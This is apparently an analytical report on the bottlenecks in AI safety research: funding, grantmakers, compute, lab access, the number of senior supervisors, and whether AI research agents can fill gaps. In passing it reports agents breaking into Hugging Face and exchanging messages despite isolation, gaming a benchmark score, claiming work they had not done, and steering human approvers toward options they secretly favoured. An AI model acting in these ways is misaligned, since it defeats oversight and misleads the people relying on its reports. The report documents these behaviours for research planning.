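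The blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a part-time grantmaker for SFF, asked how money could go unspent when he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser gave four reasons a good organisation might still want money. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on one. Its next project might be worthwhile but below Coefficient's standard. It might have found new uses for money since Coefficient last looked. Or it might be waiting for someone to investigate it. Only the last two reasons concern staff time, and he did not say how common each was.

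Marcus Abramovitch, who also makes grants, doubted the shortage of grantmakers. He divided an estimated 1,400 people in AI safety by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people for each, or about three organisations of average size. He thought this was a light workload, especially since many people in the field work for labs or governments and don't need grants, and renewals should be quick. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that he should have compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on safety if someone funded them, not with the number already in the field. Her team spends much of its time finding gaps in the field, persuading people to found organisations to fill them, and helping those organisations start.

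Funders call this active grantmaking, and it takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications. Aaron Scher pointed out in the same discussion that the case for hiring more grantmakers therefore depends largely on whether active grantmaking works. He had not seen evidence that would justify confidence in it. He suggested that if a field has plenty of money and few strong applicants, some grantmakers might do more good by leaving to work on projects themselves.

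There are examples of active grantmaking, but little evidence about its results. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start organisations, reports 30 launches and $500 million in later funding. Those figures show that people can create new organisations and attract money to them. A better test of active grantmaking would follow the organisations for three years and compare them with others started without a grantmaker's encouragement.

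Muehlhauser extended the deadline for the jobs he was advertising at Coefficient because too few people had applied, and Coefficient ended up with over 1,500 applications. Rejected applicants took this as proof that there was no shortage. Muehlhauser said that generalist roles can suit people straight out of university, but that the foundation often hires fewer people than planned because too few candidates meet its standard. It can also take on only so many junior people before it needs more experienced managers. Grantmaking therefore has a shortage of supervisors, as research does. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* adds that there is no well-developed route into the job.

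Funders can also give more with the staff they have. One reader asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring. Coefficient has moved in that direction, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. SFF's part-time recommenders advised on $63 million in its main 2026 round, about double the upper estimate. But the chief executive of the company that runs the round said there had been confusion and delays, and that the company had not gone ahead with some grants its evaluators recommended.

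Coefficient still says that staff time is the main limit on its work. It could support this by publishing how many proposals have passed an initial review, how long they have waited, and how many were eventually funded. According to *We're building grantmaking.ai*, new funders can't easily find projects or tell whether an organisation still needs money, and each one repeats research that others have already done. A shared database could speed up grantmaking without adding grantmakers.

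### Compute and access to models

Compute is expensive even for small projects. MATS lets fellows on technical tracks spend up to $16,000 a month on it, two and a half times their stipend. If all 120 fellows in a cohort spent that much for three months, it would cost almost $5.8 million. Few fellows may need the full allowance, but MATS probably wouldn't offer it unless some projects needed far more computing power than a laptop has.

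Money can mostly solve a shortage of compute. Coefficient Giving says it encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia pledged compute that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would give about 260 researchers the full MATS allowance all year. Mercor, which supplies AI labs with experts, has offered $5 million that researchers in the United States and Britain can spend partly on running commercial models.

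Access is harder to buy. Researchers can download some models and examine or retrain them as they like. They can send text to most of the labs' best models and read the replies, but cannot examine their inner workings. Only the labs can give researchers access to unreleased models or to records of what agents have done on the labs' own computers.

The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, shows how much can depend on those records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the site while taking a security test. OpenAI let outsiders from METR and Redwood Research investigate, and METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Researchers could not have learned this without access from OpenAI, however many of them there were.

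In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. If the companies keep these promises, a few outside organisations will no longer need to wait for an incident to see inside them. Evaluators could find problems that no outsider could if they can examine unfinished models, question staff and publish without the company's approval, but they might learn little more than they could from a public model if they see only what the company selects.

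Better access would also make qualified evaluators more valuable. A lab can grant access in a day, but METR says it already can't hire enough researchers. University groups and independent researchers would gain little directly, because a company is unlikely to embed hundreds of outsiders.

For other kinds of research, access may matter less than people assume. An investigator could test this by taking twenty findings about how public models behave and asking labs to check them on their best private models. If most hold, public models are enough for researchers studying such behaviour. If most fail, the field may be spending a lot of effort on the wrong systems.

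### Time and research that must happen in order

Some people doubt that recruits could help soon enough even if they had everything they needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this argument in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Many people can work on some kinds of research in parallel, but other kinds consist of steps that each depend on the one before. Speeding up the arrival of dangerous AI leaves less time for those steps, and hiring more people can't make up for the lost time.

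A formula makes the argument easier to examine. If the steps that must happen in order take *S* years, the remaining work takes *W* person-years, and *n* people share it equally, the whole project takes:

T = S + W / n

Suppose *S* is 8 years and *W* is 4,000 person-years. A thousand researchers would need 12 years, two thousand would need 10, and even a million would need slightly over 8. If dangerous systems arrive in seven years, the work won't be finished in time however many people are hired. If they arrive in ten, doubling the field from one thousand to two thousand is just enough. If they arrive in thirteen, the original thousand will finish in time without new hires.

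More time can therefore make extra people more or less valuable. If a slowdown moved the date from seven years away to ten, recruiting the extra thousand people would go from useless to decisive, but if it moved the date from ten years to thirteen, they would be unnecessary. In his essay, Amodei asks for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. In the seven-year case, the field needs both a slowdown and more researchers, though people who debate which to pursue often treat them as alternatives.

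The argument's weakness is that nobody knows how large *S* is. Historians can sometimes see afterwards which discoveries had to come first, but researchers can rarely tell in advance. People can also overlap steps that look sequential. If the next experiment depends on which of three results the current one gives, three teams can each prepare for a different result. Two of the teams will have wasted their effort, but a field with more people than it can otherwise use might reasonably accept that to save time.

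Building a workforce also takes time. In the growth model discussed in relation to supervisors, a junior researcher needs four years to become a senior one. Coefficient Giving thinks AI may transform the world within a few years, and has a team that plans for that possibility. If it is right, someone who starts a fellowship now may not become a supervisor in time to help, and an experienced engineer who moves from a lab would be much more valuable. Coefficient also argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years, because organisations need time to hire and make plans. Both arguments favour spending early, but they support training programmes only if the trainees can do useful work soon.

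### A shortage of good ideas

Adding people helps less if most of the field is working on approaches that can't succeed. MIRI, whose researchers had worked on alignment longer than almost anyone, moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication in 2024 because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. People who share MIRI's pessimism think newcomers mostly join popular projects that are easy to explain to an employer but have little bearing on the hardest problems.

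Suppose only 100 of 1,000 researchers work on approaches that could succeed. If 100 recruits spread across the field in the same proportions, ten of them will do useful work. If one person instead finds a better approach and persuades 20 randomly chosen colleagues to switch to it, about two of the 20 will already have been doing useful work, so the field gains about 18 people doing useful work, compared with ten from the 100 recruits.

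The premise that good ideas are scarce is difficult to check because experts disagree about which approaches are sound. Grant decisions are consistent with it. For example, Manifund reports that the Corrigibility Research Fund, which pays for research on AI systems that accept correction, funded eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. But the fund awarded only $132,000, so many of the others may have had good ideas and lost to better ones. A funder could learn more by recording its reasons for each rejection and counting how often it liked the applicant but thought the proposed approach could not work.

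A lack of ideas is also a reason to recruit, if newcomers can supply them. Coefficient seems to be betting on this. Its grant to Tsimerman is meant to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. Such recruits choose their own questions, whereas junior fellows usually work on somebody else's, so expanding the fellowships would do little about a lack of ideas unless some fellows went on to develop their own.

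### Ideas that nobody carries out

Other people in the field say it already has more good proposals than anyone is acting on. Advocates complain that governance researchers keep publishing ideas that nobody drafts into bills or presents to legislators. One advocate counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate on AI safety grantmaking teams, and suspects that these teams prefer to fund the kind of work they know. The two field-building organisations that complained of a lack of generalists made a similar argument about technical ideas.

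Unused proposals are not by themselves evidence of a shortage of people to promote them. Every area of policy has more proposals than laws, and some proposals deserve to be ignored. Labs may also have too little incentive to act on a good proposal, a problem the 2026 Singapore Consensus identified as a cause of many recent incidents.

Other projects do lack people. Muehlhauser lists several organisations he thinks someone should found, including one to publish credible scorecards of AI companies and others to promote ways of checking that countries keep their agreements. Coefficient has the money for them but lacks founders. In the case of the embedded evaluators, by contrast, people had proposed closer outside scrutiny for years, and the recent progress came from decisions by two chief executives, although campaigners may have influenced them.

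Funders can also try to pay for adoption directly. SFF has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for frontier labs that start inspecting one another's models before release, with independent supervision. That sum is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the prize will probably work only if a lab already wants to cooperate and needs a prompt to start. If no lab claims it, that would suggest money isn't the obstacle.

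To find out what limits the adoption of safety proposals, a funder could choose 30 specific ones that most experts support and ask, for each, whether anybody has drafted it, who has promoted it, and why the lab or government hasn't accepted it. If most have no one working on them, advocates and founders are scarce. If most have capable advocates and still fail, hiring more advocates may not help much.

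### A choice about ten million dollars

Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on junior research posts, supervisors, grantmakers or compute, and senior researchers already have as many juniors as they can supervise. New juniors would then work alone and do between 0.1 and 0.75 times as much as they would with a supervisor, the same range as in the earlier example. The table compares the four options in junior-years. One junior-year is the work that a supervised junior researcher does in a year.

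| Use of the $10 million | Yearly cost of each | What it buys | Low, in junior-years | High, in junior-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior posts | $250,000 (guess) | 40 years of work | 4 | 30 |
| Supervisors from other fields | $500,000 (based on METR's pay) | 20 years of work | 8 | 54 |
| Grantmakers | $300,000 (guess) | 5 to 33 extra years of work | 4 | 400 |
| Compute | $192,000 (the MATS limit) | A year's allowance for 52 researchers | 3 | 26 |

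The cost of a junior post includes benefits, an office and a little compute. For comparison, the MATS Residency pays salaries of $155,000 to $285,000, but to people later in their careers. Each supervisor guides three juniors who already work in the field and whose salaries someone else pays. In the high estimate, those juniors achieve only 0.1 without help. In the low estimate, they achieve 0.75, and half the supervisors cannot guide safety research. The estimate that the compute allowance raises each researcher's output by 5% to 50% is a pure guess.

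The choice between juniors and supervisors depends mainly on how much juniors achieve alone. If an unsupervised junior achieves 0.4 of what a supervised one does, the junior posts add 16 junior-years and the supervisors add 36, provided all the supervisors are competent. Junior posts add more once that fraction exceeds 0.6, or about 0.43 if only half the supervisors are competent. If unsupervised juniors achieve 0.4, compute would have to raise researchers' output by 31% to match the junior posts.

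The estimate for grantmakers covers a much wider range because it multiplies three uncertain numbers. The high estimate uses Muehlhauser's figure of $30 million a year for each grantmaker and a 10% loss in a grant's value if it comes a year late. Each year of a grantmaker's work is then worth $3 million, or 12 junior-years at $250,000 each, so three extra years would match the supervisors' 36 junior-years. The low estimate uses $10 million a year and a 2% loss. A year of a grantmaker's work is then worth only 0.8 of a junior-year, and in that case a capable researcher should stay in research. Both percentages for the loss from delay are guesses.

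The third uncertain number is how many extra grantmakers the $10 million would produce. Coefficient could employ ten of them for about $3 million a year, 0.3% of what it expects to give in 2026. It doesn't need another funder's money to hire them, so paying their salaries might add none. The $10 million would have to be spent on finding or training people Coefficient would not otherwise have hired. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested starting many people on very small grants and giving larger budgets to those who choose well. If such a scheme produced even five extra years of grantmaking, and each were as valuable as Muehlhauser believes, it would add 60 junior-years and beat every other option in the table. Without such a scheme, supervisors look like the better choice unless juniors do well without them.

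Training more juniors would be cheap, but it would make the queue for supervisors longer. Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy) gave the ARENA bootcamp about $1.04 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, so $10 million would pay for nearly ten grants of that size. The table also leaves out the juniors who later become supervisors. Their later supervision could make junior posts the best choice if the field has ten years, but in three years they would hardly have time to do enough work to justify the investment.

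### The same choice inside a frontier lab

A frontier lab's safety team can study its company's best models, and the company owns a great deal of compute. But the team may lack permission to hire, an obstacle that a few large organisations described to MATS.

A team of 100 with another $10 million a year could hire ten researchers, if each costs $1 million including shares, which is a guess. They would add as much output as ten current members (10%) if managers have time for them, and perhaps as much as three (3%) if not. Spending the $10 million on compute might raise the team's output by 1% if its experiments already run promptly, or by 15% if researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips that the company has reserved for products. These percentages are also guesses.

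| Use of $10 million a year | Low, in researchers' work | High, in researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more posts, if the company allows them | 3 | 10 |
| Ten more posts, under a fixed headcount | 0 | 0 |
| More compute for the present team | 1 | 15 |

If a company fixes the headcount of its safety team, better applicants may improve the team slightly but can't enlarge it, and outside funders can't help by training more of them. An executive who lifted the cap would add more to the team than any fellowship could. Embedded outside evaluators might avoid part of the problem, since another organisation could employ them, but they would be checking the company's work rather than doing the team's research.

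The head of the team can find out which limit applies by recording, for three months, how long experiments wait for compute and how many applicants the team wanted to hire but could not. Long waits and few such applicants would suggest that compute is the limit. If the team turned away ten such applicants and its managers had time to supervise them, it should ask for more posts.

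## Whether AI agents can make up for missing researchers

A lab may now be able to get more research done by buying compute as well as by hiring researchers. AI agents, which are programs built on language models, can write code, run experiments and continue for hours without instructions. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a post on an Anthropic blog, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe alignment as "bottlenecked by human researchers" and say they have far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If agents could pursue those directions, they could do some of the work that the field doesn't have enough researchers to do.

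How much AI agents can make up for missing researchers depends on what the agents can't do. If they instantly completed half of a researcher's work, she could finish twice as many projects. If they completed 80%, she could finish five times as many. The remaining tasks would then fill her whole week, and the field would be short of people who could do them.

### Problems that come with a score

Agents do best when a computer can score their attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each failure, they gave five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a small model to fix and three to five benchmarks that measured the problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an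 hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored a method on each benchmark by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's performance and a perfect score. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

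For all ten failures, the top method also improved performance on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

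Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities. The researchers would probably have noticed this and tried to fix it if they could have run experiments. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly due to luck.

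The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Excluding the cost of chips, five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, which would pay for less than seven hours of a researcher's time. Even if a researcher with the same tools did somewhat better, the agents might be better value.

The agents did not do measurably better when they started from a researcher's idea than when they chose their own, even though choosing a direction is usually a senior researcher's contribution. But people had already decided which failures mattered and had chosen and validated the benchmarks. That work was essential, because when agents optimised a single benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance.

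Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model behind the agents. The team has become more cautious about the result since August, when the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

### Questions without a score

Much AI safety research has no benchmark to optimise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, partly from Britain's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The agents, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for chips. The papers' authors then graded the results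 as if reviewing them for a conference.

The agents did all the engineering except for one software fault that staff had to fix. They also reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the study's researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them on weak evidence. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. A separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, yet the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the study. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

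Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. However, Kirgis and colleagues found much the same faults when they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

Newer models have not clearly overcome the problem. In *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked nine agents to pursue 15 research directions suggested by scientists, most of them from American national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed that check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

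The standard was strict, since failing one item meant failing the whole check. Most of the topics were in physics, chemistry and computing, so the results may not carry over to AI safety. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so it graded its own papers. Leniency would have raised its score, but none of its papers met all the conditions.

Agents may also add less variety than people would. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites evidence that agents explore a narrower range of questions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic technique. Thousands of such agents would mostly produce more work of the kind that is already popular, which would help little if the field mainly lacks good ideas.

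### How often people still step in

Companies use agents with people nearby to correct them, which is easier than leaving them alone for six days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction. Yet over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. That figure covers roughly the first half of 2026, counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help, and comes from an AI classifier that left out uncertain cases. OpenAI gains if people think its agents are capable, so its admission that they need this much help is fairly credible.

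Agents have already taken over some work from experienced staff. OpenAI reports that fewer researchers now attend the sessions where colleagues help them fix experiments, and that one team has stopped holding these sessions. But high-level planning is still a tiny part of what agents produce.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), reports that OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent time for every human workday in August and 5.7 by November. These figures measure how long agents ran, including time they spent on failed work. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, or about $13,000 a month. Matching that spending would take up most of a MATS fellow's maximum compute allowance.

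Pistillo and colleagues also quote Anthropic as saying that its agent sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input. By the idle-capacity test, agents are not the limiting input there, but the people who direct them may be. However, idle sessions cost very little, so researchers may leave many open for convenience.

### When checking becomes the limit

Suppose a senior researcher has 20 hours a week to check experiments, each takes her an hour, and her juniors run ten a week. Agents then let the team run *k* times as many. The number she checks is:

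checked experiments = min(10k, 20)

| Experiments run each week | Checked | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 80 |

Output stops rising once agents have doubled the number of experiments, because no more results can be checked. Tripling the number of experiments adds ten unchecked results a week. A second senior researcher would double the number of results that can be checked each week. Clearer reports that took half an hour to check would also double it, but confusing reports that took two hours would cut it to ten, and agents would then add nothing to output.

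Lower quality could also cancel the gain. If half of the juniors' ten experiments are sound, the senior finds five sound results a week. If only a quarter of the agents' experiments are sound, she also finds five among the 20 she has time to check. The agents would then have tripled the number of experiments and taken up all her checking time without giving her any more sound results.

AI reviewers might help by screening the work first. If they discarded half of the unsound experiments and mistakenly discarded a tenth of the sound ones, 18 of 30 experiments would reach the senior researcher. Almost seven of those would be sound, about 35% more than the juniors produced alone. It is uncertain whether real AI reviewers are this good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), based on reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, reports that panels of three AI reviewers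 commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human panels commented on, but made only about half of the human panels' specific criticisms. Most of the AI reviewers' additional points were correct. They would therefore be useful assistants to a senior researcher, but could not replace her well.

Software companies have already faced a similar increase in work that needs checking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes rose 3.1-fold from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold.

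| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that changes with a written human comment rose only about 1.7-fold, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still made about three commented reviews a month but approved about twice as many changes without comment. Three a month is so few that reviewers could surely have done more. They may not have been willing to give more attention, or they may have thought that most changes didn't need a comment.

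The share of code changes that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the acceptance rate is a weak measure of quality when reviews have become less thorough. Code is also easier to correct than research, because a fault often shows up when someone runs the program. A false conclusion about whether a model is safe could go unnoticed until the model causes harm.

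*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that are not trying to deceive anyone may make systematic errors on questions that people find hard to judge, and that both people and other agents may miss these errors. Missed errors would give people false confidence that a model is safe. Human approval may not prevent this. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people, 86% of the time, chose the option that their agent was secretly favouring.

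Safety research may also be at a disadvantage because its results are harder to check. Companies can often score whether a model has become more capable, so agents can speed up capabilities work more easily. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, and that its internal AI systems had probably contributed. If agents speed up capabilities research more than safety research, safety researchers will have less time for work that must be done in sequence, even though agents speed up their work too.

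### Whether to keep training juniors

Employers told MATS in late 2025 that senior engineers get much more from AI tools than juniors do. Seniors notice when an agent has designed a program badly, while juniors often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. The employers expected demand for junior staff who carry out technical work to fall within two to five years. They thought people who could choose good questions and direct agents would become more valuable.

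This forecast comes from interested parties. Some of the employers were AI companies that benefit when customers believe agents can replace junior staff. MATS can present its programme as a way to develop the judgement employers say they will want.

The measured gap between juniors and seniors is less clear. At the software company, adopting AI raised output by 27% for the most junior tier, 42% for senior engineers and 39% for the tier above them. These differences were too uncertain for He and colleagues to conclude that seniors gained more. But a count of code changes wouldn't show whether a senior later had to rewrite a junior's work.

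One possible response is to train fewer juniors. If agents can run juniors' experiments for a few dollars an hour, seniors might do better to check agents' work than to supervise juniors. The opposite response is to train more juniors now. If agents lack judgement and people need years to acquire it, the field will have enough experienced people later only if it starts training them early.

Suppose that, from today, each senior takes on half as many juniors. In the growth model for supervisors, this doesn't affect the number of seniors for four years, because the people who become seniors in that time are already in training. After eight years, the field has about 162 seniors for every 100 it has now, instead of 223.

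In return, a senior who gives each junior two hours a week eventually supervises 1.5 juniors instead of three, which saves her three hours a week. She could use that time to check 23 experiments a week instead of 20, a gain of 15%. The full gain would take four years to arrive, as the present juniors finish. The cut therefore brings a modest and gradual improvement but leaves 27% fewer seniors in eight years.

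That trade could still be worthwhile if agents acquire good judgement soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before someone who starts a four-year training now would finish. If it succeeds and the system can both produce research and judge it reliably, the missing senior researchers may hardly matter. If agents keep improving at engineering but still choose weak experiments, the field will need those researchers badly. Training people who turn out not to be needed would waste some training, but a shortage of senior researchers would take years to repair, so a large cut in training looks premature on present evidence.

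The case for changing what juniors do is stronger. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper about software engineering, warns that automation can leave people responsible for rare, difficult cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. A junior who only passes instructions to agents might never learn to recognise a bad experiment. She might learn more by predicting the result before an agent runs an experiment, repeating some of the agent's work by hand, and looking for errors that a senior has already found.

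To test whether juniors can learn to check agents' work, a training programme could plant flaws in papers written by agents, then give the papers to juniors trained in different ways and to senior researchers. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar test for the people who approve decisions at AI companies. If trained juniors found nearly as many flaws as seniors, three juniors each spending 20 hours a week on checking could raise the number of experiments their team checked from 20 to 80. The field would then have a reason to recruit juniors even if agents ran every experiment.
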